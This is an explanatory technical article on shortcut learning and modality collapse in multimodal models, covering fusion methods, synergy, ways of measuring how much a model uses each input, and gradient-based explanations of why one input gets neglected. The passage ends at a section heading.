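# Shortcut learning and modality collapse in multimodal models, and what fusion methods can do about it

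## Input streams, fusion and shortcuts

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes more than one kind of input, such as a photograph and a question about it, or a camera image and a depth reading. Each kind of input is a modality. Engineers combine modalities because each one carries information the others lack, but ordinary training does not ensure that a model uses them all. Many trained models rely on one input and make little use of the rest, a failure researchers call modality collapse.

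Suppose a robot arm has to learn from a few hundred human demonstrations to pick a mug off a table. Its inputs are a colour image and a point cloud, which is a list of three-dimensional coordinates of points on the surfaces in front of the sensor. The camera position and table height are the same in every demonstration, so each pixel on the table top corresponds to one spot in the room, and the mug's position in the image determines its position in space. A network can therefore reproduce every demonstration from the image alone. If someone later raises the table by ten centimetres, the point cloud shows the change, but a controller that never learned to use the point cloud sends the gripper to the wrong place.

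*DIPOLE* (Tang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot controller, or policy, on colour images and point clouds together. *Towards Fusing Point Cloud and Visual Representations for Imitation Learning* (Donat, Jia and colleagues, 2025) did the same and explained why both inputs are useful. Images are cheap to collect and rich in texture and meaning, but they contain no explicit 3D coordinates. Point clouds supply the geometry, though software usually has to thin them out first, which loses fine detail. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, each input alone did well at some tasks and badly at others, so a robot that neglects one input may do worse at some tasks. Designers do not normally choose how much weight each input gets. Training settles that implicitly, as *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) points out.

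### From inputs to a prediction

An encoder is the part of a network that turns one raw input into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. In the policy that Tang and colleagues built, the image encoder outputs 512 numbers, and the point-cloud encoder reduces 4,096 sampled points to 128. A fusion module then combines the two vectors, and a last component turns the combination into an output. That component is a classifier when the output is a category. In a robot it produces movements, but the structure is the same:

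prediction = classifier(fusion(encoder A(input A), encoder B(input B)))

Training adjusts the parameters, the many numbers inside all four components. The loss is a single number that measures how far the prediction is from the right answer, which here is the movement the human demonstrator made. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how quickly the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. The training algorithm uses the gradient to move each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on new examples.

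The loss depends only on the prediction, so a robot that uses the image alone gets the same loss as one that combines the image and point cloud, if both reproduce the demonstrator's movements. Once the model has brought the loss near zero using the image, little gradient remains to train the point-cloud encoder.

### Where the inputs meet

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of models for cancer analysis, sorts fusion methods by the stage at which they combine inputs. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed inputs before the main model. For the robot, this could mean giving each point in the cloud the colour of the matching pixel and feeding the coloured cloud to a single network. Intermediate fusion runs each input through its own encoder and combines the resulting features, as in the formula above. Late fusion runs each input through its own complete model and combines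 the predictions, for instance by averaging or voting. *MILES* (2025) describes intermediate fusion as the most common arrangement.

The names for fusion types vary across fields, which can mislead anyone comparing papers. *Multimodal Machine Learning*, a widely used survey by Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017), noted that some researchers call the joining of feature vectors "early fusion". Under the stage-based scheme, this is intermediate fusion whenever encoders come first. In work on vision-language models, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses "late fusion" for connecting a separately trained image encoder to a language model, which does not involve averaging two finished predictions.

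The simplest fusion module is concatenation, which joins the vectors end to end. The robot's 512 image numbers and 128 point-cloud numbers become a list of 640. Donat and colleagues observe that this keeps all the feature information but gives the two streams no structured way to interact. Concatenation also doesn't prevent the model from learning to rely on only one stream. The next layer multiplies every entry by a learned weight, and if the weights on the last 128 entries stay near zero, the point cloud has little effect on what the robot does.

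Cross-attention is more selective. It uses the features of one input to pick out and average features of another. When image features attend to point-cloud features, the layer multiplies each image feature by a learned matrix to produce a query, and each point-cloud feature by two other learned matrices to produce a key and a value. It scores each query against every key with a dot product, which is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions, and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output for each query is the weighted average of the values. For an image patch that shows the mug's handle, a well-trained layer would put most of the weight on points near the handle, adding the handle's depth to the image stream. However, the matrices are learned in the same training as the rest of the model, and later layers may not use the result. Tang and colleagues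 map both feature vectors to a common length of 256 and apply attention in both directions.

### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning is older than multimodal models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. The cue that such a rule depends on is usually called a shortcut too. The paper reaches its definition by elimination. Most of the rules a network could implement fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new samples of the same kind, which is overfitting. The rules that pass both tests include the one the designer intended and the shortcuts, and telling them apart requires data that differ systematically from the training set.

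Their toy example is a small network that learns to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned position. Using shape or counting white pixels would have worked just as well on the training set, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

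All of that happens within a single image, as when a classifier relies on texture and mistakes a cat with elephant skin for an elephant. Relying on only one of two inputs is a separate fault, and either fault can occur without the other. A robot might recognise the mug in the image by its shape and still ignore the point cloud. Another might use both streams but, in both, respond to the tray under the mug instead of the mug.

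A shortcut in one input can cause a model to neglect another. Suppose every mug in the demonstrations is red. A red patch is about the easiest thing an image encoder can learn to detect, and because the camera and table are fixed, the patch's location is enough to determine the movement. The loss therefore falls quickly. The mug's outline in the point cloud would support the same movement, but if it takes longer to learn, little error remains by then for it to correct. The trained robot follows red patches and fails on a white mug, even though the geometry in the point cloud is the same as in training.

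Geirhos and colleagues connect this to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They also compare it to the blocking effect in animal learning, in which an animal that already associates a light flash with food sometimes fails to learn that a new, equally reliable signal predicts food too.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed on a real robot arm that a policy can learn to follow an irrelevant visual cue instead of its instruction. They took π0, a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, and trained it further on two sets of demonstrations. One set always paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other always paired viewpoint B with instruction D. The viewpoint alone was therefore enough to identify the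 task during training, so the policy didn't need the instruction. When given instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. On such swapped combinations, the policy succeeded at a rate of 0.2, and its score for following the viewpoint instead of the instruction was 0.6.

Their analysis puts a number on how tempting the cue is. It uses normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two quantities are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large sets of demonstrations that share no viewpoints and no instructions, and in which the two vary independently within each set, the score is

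4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety, in bits, of the viewpoints and of the instructions inside the two sets. With a single viewpoint and a single instruction per set, C is 0 and the score is 1, so the instruction adds nothing to what the viewpoint already reveals. With two equally common viewpoints and two equally common instructions in each set, C is 4 and the score falls to 0.5.

They therefore added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, so that the viewpoint no longer determined the task. If the new object makes up half of the data at each viewpoint, the score comes to 0.4. In their test, viewpoint-following disappeared and success on the swapped combinations rose to 0.75. The experiment involved one arm and a handful of tasks, so the exact rates deserve little weight, but the improvement is clear enough, and it came from changing the data without changing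 the architecture.

### Redundancy and synergy

Whether a model can afford to neglect an input depends on how the inputs share information about the answer. A simpler job for the robot makes this exact. It now has to push blocks to the left or to the right. The camera looks straight down, so that only the image reveals a block's colour and only the point cloud reveals its height. In one workshop, colour and height always go together, and the two kinds of block are equally common:

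| Colour (image) | Height (point cloud) | Correct push |
|---|---|---|
| red | short | left |
| blue | tall | right |

Colour and height are redundant inputs for this task. Colour supplies one bit of information about the correct push, enough to decide between two equally likely options. Height supplies the same bit, so the two together still supply only one. A network that uses colour alone makes no mistakes in this workshop, so training it on more data from there will not penalise it for ignoring height.

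In another workshop all four kinds of block occur equally often:

| Colour (image) | Height (point cloud) | Correct push |
|---|---|---|
| red | short | left |
| red | tall | right |
| blue | short | right |
| blue | tall | left |

The rule is now the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two inputs. Half of the red blocks go left and half go right, and the same holds for blue, short and tall blocks. Either input alone provides zero bits of information about the direction, while both together provide one. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, call this the canonical example of synergy, meaning information that appears only when the inputs are combined. Averaging the predictions of two single-input models cannot recover this information, because neither model can exceed 50% accuracy.

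Real tasks mix these patterns. In *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence*, Liang (2024) uses a smile during an obviously funny joke as an example of redundancy, and sarcasm, where words and tone of voice disagree, as an example of synergy. Redundancy is also useful. According to Baltrušaitis and colleagues, early speech recognisers that also tracked the speaker's lips improved mainly when the sound was noisy. One input can also contain unique information that the other lacks.

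*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) brought a formal version of this accounting into multimodal learning. The total information that two inputs carry about the answer is the sum of redundancy, the unique share of each input, and synergy. Synergy is the real total minus the smallest total found in any hypothetical distribution of the data that preserves how each input on its own relates to the answer. In the second workshop, deciding the answer by a coin toss that ignored colour and height would preserve both relations, so the minimum is zero and the whole bit is synergy.

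Measures of synergy can disagree more when the rule is less tidy. If the robot had to push right only when a block was both blue and tall, Liang and colleagues' method would give 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. The three older synergy measures that Griffith and Koch reviewed give about 0.10, 0.19 and 0.5 bits.

Synergy protects against neglect only when no easier cue is available. Without such a cue, a model in the second workshop must use both inputs to do better than chance. Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026), in *SynIB*, trained an ordinary fusion network on an XOR task and added to one input a cue that correlated with the label during training but not at test time. Once the correlation strength reached 0.6, test accuracy fell to chance. The XOR rule was still learnable, since a modified training objective, given the location of the misleading feature, kept accuracy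 near 100% at every strength.

Overall accuracy can hide the loss. In another of their experiments, only a tenth of the examples needed both inputs. Ordinary training reached 94.4% accuracy overall but only 50.1% on that tenth, no better than chance.

It is harder to establish how often real tasks need both inputs. Kontras and colleagues found that 26.5% of test examples in Hateful Memes, a collection of images with captions, were misclassified by all the single-input models, against 2.5% in MOSI, a set of opinion videos labelled for sentiment. These figures are rough, since all the single-input models may also fail on an example because it is mislabelled or hard. But on a dataset like MOSI, a model could make almost no use of one input and still get nearly the same test score.

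## What modality collapse is and how it is measured

Modality collapse occurs when a jointly trained model makes little use of an input that holds information useful for its task. Demonstrating it requires separate evidence that the model underuses the input and that the input is useful. For example, a robot's model that ignores the point cloud has not collapsed if the point cloud never adds useful information to the image.

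"Useful" has to mean useful to a model that already has the other inputs. If Y is the correct answer, X₁ the image and X₂ the point cloud, the amount the point cloud adds is the conditional mutual information

I(Y; X₂ | X₁) = H(Y | X₁) − H(Y | X₁, X₂)

where H is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains for someone who knows the inputs after the bar. In the accounting of redundancy and synergy above, this equals the unique information in X₂ plus the synergy. The separate amounts vary with the measure of redundancy, as the review *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) notes, but this sum does not, because the two entropies fix it.

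### From generative models to classifiers

The term comes from work on variational autoencoders, which are generative models that compress an example into a short code and reconstruct it from that code. *Handling Incomplete Heterogeneous Data using VAEs* (Nazabal, Olmos and colleagues, 2018) presents one for tables whose columns hold different kinds of data. A table might list people's heights, between 1.5 and 2 metres, next to incomes in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such differences in scale can let a few columns dominate the gradient. Rescaling the numerical columns inside the network cut the error in filling in missing numbers from 0.165 to 0.074 on a wine dataset.

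In *Mitigating Modality Collapse in Multimodal VAEs via Impartial Optimization*, Javaloy, Meghdadi and Valera (2022) used "modality collapse" to describe autoencoders that fit some modalities and neglect the rest, for instance by reconstructing an image well and its caption badly. They credited Nazabal's team with the idea that disparities between gradients cause the collapse. They also noted that Shi and colleagues rejected one training objective in 2019 because the model's joint code collapsed onto the encoder of a single modality.

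*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta et al., 2025) traces a parallel line of work on classifiers to a 2020 finding that single-input classifiers often beat multimodal ones. It applies the term "modality collapse" to any fusion model that relies on only some of its inputs. The setting matters for diagnosis because neglecting the caption raises the loss of an autoencoder, which has to reproduce it, but may not raise the loss of a classifier.

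### What it is easily confused with

*MiMIC* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes modality collapse, a property of the trained model, from a missing input, a condition of the test. Collapse does harm even when every input is present, but removing an input can expose it. Li, Ding and colleagues trained two systems to find images that match a written query, then removed the captions that normally come with the images. Marvel, which feeds images and captions into one language model, found only 9.52% of the relevant images within its top 100 results. UniVL-DR, which encodes the two separately and adds the encodings, found 34.77%. Removing the captions exposed Marvel's existing neglect of the images. Marvel was the better system overall on the original dataset, so an ordinary benchmark would have ranked it higher.

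Modality collapse is different from mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few of the kinds of output in its training data. For example, a model trained on images of cats and dogs might produce only cats. "Mode" here means a peak in a probability distribution, so mode collapse can occur in a model with only one modality.

Low-rank features vary along only a few independent directions. Chaudhuri's team argues that a bias towards such features helps cause collapse, but features can be low-rank without collapse. In the workshop with the XOR rule, a fusion layer needs to pass on just one number, the direction of the push, which depends fully on both colour and height.

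Hallucination is output that the input does not support, such as a description of a dog that isn't in the photo. A model may hallucinate because it neglects the image or because it uses the image but misreads it. A model that ignores the image can still often guess correctly.

### When low use is a fault

A model that receives two identical copies of an image loses nothing by reading only one. If the copies come from two cameras and either camera may fail, relying on one becomes a fault, because the task then includes examples in which only the other camera's copy is intact.

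It is harder to judge a model that ignores a weak but complementary input. Suppose colour indicates the correct push for 90% of blocks and height does so for 60%, with independent errors and equally many pushes each way. Height adds about 0.01 bits of information, which is never enough to justify overruling colour, so a model that ignores it loses no accuracy. However, the model's confidence no longer reflects whether the two inputs agree. A model that uses both should be 93% sure when they agree and 86% sure when they disagree, while a model that uses only colour is 90% sure every time. If an operator inspects every push below 90% confidence, low use of height is a minor fault, because pushes on which the inputs disagree can go uninspected.

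In the XOR task, each input adds a full bit of information about the label once the other is known, so a model that ignores either input can only guess. The task also shows that an input's usefulness can't be judged by how well a model does with that input alone, because both inputs would then seem worthless. *BioSync* (2026) includes a similar test for wearable sensors, in which the class is the sign of the product of one hidden heart signal and one hidden brain signal.

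Suppose colour determines the correct push for 98% of blocks, but glare hides it on the other 2%, where only a noisy height sensor can help. Ignoring height lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, because the model still guesses half of the glare blocks correctly. A model that let the noisy sensor influence every decision could be less accurate still, because new errors on just over 1% of the other blocks would cancel the gain on the glare blocks. Low average use of height is therefore appropriate, and the problem is low use on the glare blocks. How serious that is depends on what happens when the robot gets one of them wrong.

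Finding this kind of fault requires measuring each example separately. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) describes such measurement as an open issue and proposes a method. *MSCR* (2026) uses a simpler method for sound and video. It groups test examples by which single-input models get them right, then reports the joint model's accuracy in each group.

### Removing an input

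The commonest measure is the drop in accuracy under input ablation. For a model that answers questions about images, it is

drop = accuracy(image, question) − accuracy(replacement, question)

where the replacement may be a blank image or one from another example. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, swap in inputs from randomly chosen test examples and average the result. They then divide the drop by one of two quantities. Take a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on a task where always giving the commonest answer scores 50%. Dividing by the room above that baseline gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which helps when comparing tasks. Dividing by the model's own accuracy gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which helps when comparing models on one task.

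Blanking an input can produce a large drop in a model that barely uses it. Suppose a controller codes colour c as +1 for blue and −1 for red, measures height h in centimetres, and pushes right whenever

2c + 0.5(h − 20)

is positive. Every block is between 19 and 21 centimetres tall, so the height term stays between −0.5 and 0.5 and never changes a decision. Blanking the height sets h to 0. The height term becomes −10 and the robot pushes everything left. If half the blocks should go right, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and the whole drop comes from a value the controller never met in training.

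Swapping in another block's height avoids the problem here and gives a drop of zero. But a swap creates unfamiliar combinations even when each part is familiar. *SHAPE* (2022) adds that swaps between examples with the same label and swaps between examples with different labels can change the score in opposite directions and cancel out.

A drop of zero does not prove that the model ignores the removed modality either. A model that averages two identical images uses both, yet it keeps its accuracy when it loses one. The weak height cue above changes the model's confidence but none of its answers, so it has no effect on accuracy. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) also notes that a model may use the image and still answer incorrectly, in which case removing the image often leaves the score for that example at zero.

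### Answerable without an input, or answered without it

Many papers train a separate model on one input and compare it with the full model. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) defines modality collapse by this comparison, as a single-input model being about as accurate as the multimodal one. But in visual question answering, high accuracy from the question alone shows only that the questions can be answered without the image, not that a model given the image ignored it. Under this definition, any multimodal model given two identical inputs would count as collapsed, however it used them.

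Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the difference on pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70%, far above chance, and a model with both sentences scored 91%. They then rewrote the context in 600 examples that a weak baseline had got right, so that the correct answer changed while the other sentence stayed the same. This is a conflict test, because the unchanged sentence still favours the old answer. Its score is

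follow rate = edited examples answered with the new label / all edited examples

The full model followed the edit in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of edit. It followed only 42% of edits of the eighth kind, which rewrote the premise so that a hypothesis the original had left open became true. So the model used the premise most of the time, even though it could have performed adequately on the dataset without it.

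*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that takes less work because it needs no rewriting. It replaces one part of the input with the same part of a random example, so that the two parts are almost always unrelated. The test uses only examples where the model originally predicted some relation, and counts how often the prediction changes. Hand checks found that the answer should change in 92% of the pairs from VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images, and in at least 96% on the other nine datasets. Reliance on one part depended mainly on the dataset. When the prompt for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained more worked examples, its accuracy rose but its predictions changed less often after the replacement.

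Conflict tests make a model choose between cues that may rarely conflict in real data. In the example with the 90% and 60% cues, the best possible model follows colour in every conflict, but it still uses height to set its confidence. A low follow rate is therefore strong evidence of a fault only when the edited input determines the correct answer.

### The conditional utilization rate

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, avoid blank inputs by intervening inside the network. Their models have one branch for each input, and fusion modules pass summaries between the branches. Each branch makes its own prediction, and the model averages the two. To cut an input out of the other branch's prediction, they replace its summary with the average summary over the training set. For hand gestures filmed in colour and in depth, the conditional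 utilization rate of depth is

u(depth | colour) = (A − A′) / A

where A is the accuracy of the colour branch when it receives depth summaries, and A′ its accuracy when it receives only their average. In one trained model the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour. For a branch that started at 80% accuracy, a rate of 0.63 would mean a fall to about 30%, and a rate of 0.01 a fall to about 79%.

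Their explanation, the greedy learner hypothesis, is that a network comes to rely on the input it learns from faster and does not go on to learn from the other. To test it, they trained dozens of models on each of three tasks, varying the learning rate and the random starting parameters. The gap between the two rates averaged about 0.4 for gestures, 0.3 for coloured digits and 0.1 for 3D objects seen from the front and the rear.

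They also gave both branches the same input. The average gap was then near zero, yet many individual models still relied heavily on one of the two copies. Because the copies were identical, training alone had produced the imbalance. These models had not collapsed in the sense used here, because they missed no information. Unequal utilization rates are a reason to look further, but they are weak evidence of collapse until someone shows that the neglected input would have helped.

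The digit task does show a joint model underusing one of its inputs. Each handwritten digit came as a grey image and a coloured one, and the colour matched the digit during training but hardly at all in testing. A model trained only on the grey images reached 99% accuracy. The ordinary joint model reached 45%, close to the 41% of a model trained only on the coloured images. The gesture task gives weaker evidence. The joint model scored 79.8% and the best single-input model 77.6%, and it's unclear how much more the colour video could have contributed.

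The rate can only be measured on a finished model, so Wu and colleagues devised a proxy they could track during training. At every step, they divide the squared size of the gradient by the squared size of the parameters it updates, and they add up these ratios over training. To get the conditional learning speed of depth, they divide the total for the fusion parameters that bring depth into the colour branch by the total for the colour branch's own parameters, then take the logarithm. The gaps in learning speed were distributed much like the gaps in utilization. Both gaps grew on the object task when the team penalised large parameters more strongly, a common way to discourage overfitting.

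When the gap between the speeds exceeds a set tolerance, their training algorithm holds the fusion signal entering one branch at its recent average for five steps, so that the branch must learn from its own input. Accuracy on the digits rose from 45% to 91%. Most of the remaining error came from averaging in the misleading coloured branch, since the grey branch alone scored 99%. Accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 91.4% on objects, and from 79.8% to 80.2% on gestures, which is within the variation between runs. A variant that picked its steps at random reduced the gap in use between the gesture modalities to about 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the guided version, but was no more accurate. Showing that a model has collapsed therefore doesn't settle whether equal use is worth pursuing.

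The rate is also limited in practice because it requires a separate prediction for each branch, and most vision-language models produce a single output from a shared network.

### Probing the encoders

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on the features of a frozen encoder. Comparing two encoders for the same input gives

gap = probe accuracy(encoder trained alone) − probe accuracy(encoder trained jointly)

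A large gap suggests that joint training left the encoder underdeveloped. Chaudhuri and colleagues made this kind of comparison on hospital records, using loss instead of accuracy. They compared a linear readout of the eliminated input's jointly trained encoder with the same encoder trained on its own.

A small gap is weak evidence that the model uses both modalities, because the jointly trained encoder may hold good features that later layers multiply by weights near zero. In the XOR task, there is no gap because a probe on either input alone can do no better than chance, even in a model that uses both inputs perfectly.

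### Do the inputs interact?

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, ask whether a model combines its inputs in any way beyond adding up separate evidence from each. They run the model on every text t paired with every image v in the test set, including mismatched pairs, and compute

additive score(t, v) = average for t over all images + average for v over all texts − overall average

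This additive projection is the sum of a text part and an image part that best approximates the model's scores in squared error. If accuracy falls when the additive scores replace the original ones, the model was using interactions between text and image.

Suppose a perfect model in the XOR workshop outputs 1 for right and 0 for left. Its average output is ½ for red, blue, short and tall blocks alike, so the additive score is ½ for every block and accuracy falls to chance. The earlier rule was to push right only if the block is both blue and tall. Under that rule, the averages are ½ for blue and for tall, 0 for red and for short, and ¼ overall. Blue, tall blocks then score ¾ and no other block scores above ¼, so a cutoff at ½ still gets every block right. The test therefore shows no loss of accuracy, even though the rule contains half a bit of synergy by Liang and colleagues' measure. Of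 the 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs, an additive model fails only on XOR and its opposite.

On real data, Hessel and Lee applied the projection to LXMERT, a 2019 vision-language model that uses cross-attention, and its accuracy on VQA 2.0 fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. That dataset was balanced so that the question alone would not be enough to answer correctly. On six of seven tasks without such balancing, including sentiment and popularity on social media, the best models lost almost no performance. The projection does not change a model that uses only text, or one that adds up strong evidence from text and image, so the test can detect a lack of interaction between modalities but cannot by itself detect collapse.

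InterSHAP, a newer score, estimates what share of a model's behaviour comes from interactions. It builds on the difference

f(both) − f(image only) − f(text only) + f(neither)

which is zero for an additive model, as *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) explains. The shares can still be tiny. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 5.78% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, and 1.34% on the medical dataset MIMIC. A training objective meant to encourage synergy raised these to 7.32% and 2.54%. Low shares like these could mean that the models missed the interactions or that the tasks contain few.

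### Shares of a prediction, and why the measures disagree

MM-SHAP, the measure that Parcalabescu and Frank propose, disregards accuracy and asks how far each input moves the model's output. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each adds to every possible group. With only an image and a text, the image's value is

½ [f(image) − f(neither)] + ½ [f(both) − f(text)]

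Suppose the model's output is 0.1 with both the image and text masked, 0.3 with only the image, 0.5 with only the text, and 0.9 with both. Averaged over the two orders in which the inputs can be added, the image contributes 0.3 and the text 0.5, so the text's share is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The real method computes a value for every word piece and image patch, then adds up the absolute values within each modality.

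This makes the measure usable on wrong answers. On a harder set of counting examples, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, while its text share barely changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. The same property is a weakness when diagnosing collapse, because an input that only adds noise to the output still gets a share. Masking also brings back the problem of unfamiliar values, since the method sets masked image patches to zero. In the controller with the formula 2c + 0.5(h − 20), zeroing the inputs would credit height with about 10 units and colour with 2, so height would get 83% of the credit even though the controller's decisions never depend on it.

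Results for LXMERT on questions about images show how far the measures can diverge on one model:

| Measure | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an input, in Parcalabescu and Frank | 72.5% accuracy with both, 31% without the image, 8% without the question | The question matters more |
| Perceptual score, in Parcalabescu and Frank | 32.5 for the image, 41.6 for the question | The question matters more |
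| Text share by MM-SHAP | 51.5% | The two matter about equally |
| Additive projection, in Hessel and Lee | Accuracy falls from 70.3% to 40.5% | The inputs interact |

Part of the disagreement comes from the task. In any model, deleting the question hurts performance more than deleting the image, because a model can tell from "How many dogs are there?" that the answer is a number, but it can't tell from the image alone what was asked.

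Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that LXMERT relies more on the image than on text, whereas Gat and colleagues found the opposite. But the 41.9% text share that Parcalabescu and Frank cite comes from a different task, judging whether a caption fits an image. By their measure, the text share on the questions that Gat and colleagues used is slightly above half.

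## How gradient descent starves the slower input

In their greedy-learner experiments, Wu and colleagues found that networks relied on whichever input they learned from faster. This happens because of how gradients from the loss update the encoders, which a few lines of algebra can show for the simplest kind of fusion.

### One error signal for two encoders

Take the workshop where red blocks are short and go left, and blue blocks are tall and go right. One encoder reads colour from the image and the other reads height from the point cloud. Each produces a score, a number that is positive when it favours the correct push and negative when it favours the wrong one. The model adds the two scores:

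s = s(colour) + s(height)

The logistic function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the sum into the probability that the model gives to the correct push. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is −log σ(s). As s rises, this loss falls at the rate 1 − σ(s), which is the probability the model still gives to the wrong push. A gradient step therefore changes a parameter w of the height encoder by

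learning rate × [1 − σ(s)] × (effect of w on s(height))

The colour encoder's parameters follow the same rule, with s(colour) in the last factor. The bracketed term is the error signal, which is the same for both encoders.

At the start both scores are 0 and the error signal is 0.5. Suppose colour is easy to learn, and the colour encoder alone soon brings the score to 4. The model now gives the correct push a probability of 0.982, so the error signal is 0.018. The height encoder has learned nothing yet, but it now learns about 28 times more slowly than at the start.

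*Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei et al., 2022) derives the same result for sound and video with any number of classes. Its model applies a linear classifier to the concatenated feature vectors. The classifier's weights split into a block for sound and a block for video, so its output is still a sum of two scores. On VGGSound, a collection of video clips in 309 classes, the joint model beat both single-input models. Yet both of its encoders, when frozen and probed, were less accurate than the same encoders trained alone. The drop in accuracy was larger for video, as one would expect in a dataset built around sounds. These results fit the algebra, because each encoder's success shrinks the training signal for both, but other faults in joint training could also leave weak encoders.

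Each example has its own error signal, which limits the effect. Suppose glare hides the colour of 2% of the blocks. For these blocks, the score stays at 0 and the signal at 0.5. When the score on the other 98% is 4, the average signal across all blocks is about 0.028, and more than a third of it comes from the glare blocks. When the score reaches 8, 97% of the average signal comes from them. So the height encoder keeps learning from the blocks whose colour is hidden, unless the network finds another way to fit them.

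The effect is usually called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. The more frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

### From slower learning to neglect

A smaller error signal slows both encoders by the same factor, so it cannot by itself explain why a model learns to use one input and not the other. Suppose the colour input is +1 or −1, the height input is +0.5 or −0.5, and each branch multiplies its input by a single weight that starts at zero. The colour weight always grows twice as fast as the height weight, so when the score reaches 4, colour contributes 3.2 and height 0.8. Height's share of the score stays at one fifth however long training continues.

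Suppose we add one more layer to each branch and keep the inputs and the loss the same. Each branch now multiplies its input by two weights in succession, all starting at 0.01. The gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor, so weights grow in proportion to their current size, and the faster branch's lead compounds. When the score reaches 4, colour contributes 3.99 and height 0.01. Further training shrinks height's share even more.

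### Modality competition

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proved that a race of this kind can determine which input a late-fusion network learns. The network has two inputs and K classes. Each encoder is one layer of neurons, with a separate group for each class, and the network scores each class by summing the responses of its neurons in both encoders. The final layer's weights are fixed at 1, so training changes only the encoders. A neuron's response is zero when its weighted input is negative, rises as a power q of at least 3 when that input is small and positive, and rises linearly beyond that.

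The data are artificial too. Each class has its own pattern in each input, and the patterns within an input are orthogonal. An example contains its own class's pattern, the patterns of a few other classes, and noise. With a small probability, μ₁ for the first input and μ₂ for the second, the example's own pattern is weaker than the others. Huang and colleagues then call the input *insufficient*, because it doesn't determine the class. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent on cross-entropy with small steps. The theorems hold with high probability when K is large.

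Under these assumptions, a network trained on the first input alone reaches zero training error and a test error of about μ₁. It therefore fits the insufficient training examples without learning anything that helps it classify new ones. The joint network also reaches zero training error, but it learns each class's pattern from only one of the inputs.

The proof tracks the strongest response to a class's pattern among the neurons in each encoder. Early in training, this response grows at a rate roughly proportional to its own value raised to the power q − 1, or its square if q is 3. Suppose the responses start at 0.0010 and 0.0011 and are otherwise equal. When the larger one reaches 1, the smaller has reached only 0.011, so a 10% lead has become about ninetyfold. After that the loss falls, and the smaller response stays near its starting level until training has almost converged.

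The lead comes partly from the strength of the pattern in the data and partly from the random starting weights. Even an input with a far weaker pattern keeps a non-negligible chance of winning. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each input wins, the joint model's test error is close to

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

With μ₁ = 2%, μ₂ = 6% and p₁ = 0.75, the error is 3%, which is worse than using the first input alone. A model that learned both patterns for every class could do much better, since it would make errors mainly on examples where both inputs are insufficient.

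According to the theorem, the winning input can differ from class to class, so a model may neglect an input on some classes but not on others. Huang and colleagues saw this when they jointly trained a model on items with pictures and text, then tested its image encoder alone. The encoder's accuracy was zero on some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", that an image-only model could partly recognise. The text encoder also had gaps in the classes it recognised.

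The formal bound is also weaker than the paper's description of it. Under the theorem, a losing encoder used alone has a test error of at least 1/K, which the paper calls almost random guessing. But a random guess among K classes is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. For 100 classes, the bound guarantees an error of at least 1%, while guessing gives 99%. The proof outline supports a stronger conclusion than the bound, since the encoder learns almost nothing about the classes it loses.

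If the encoders' initial state determines which modality wins the competition, changing that state should change the outcome. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) uses the same theoretical setting and adds a training stage that sets each encoder's strength before joint training begins. Its analysis shows that this stage can prevent the competition.

### How long the second input waits

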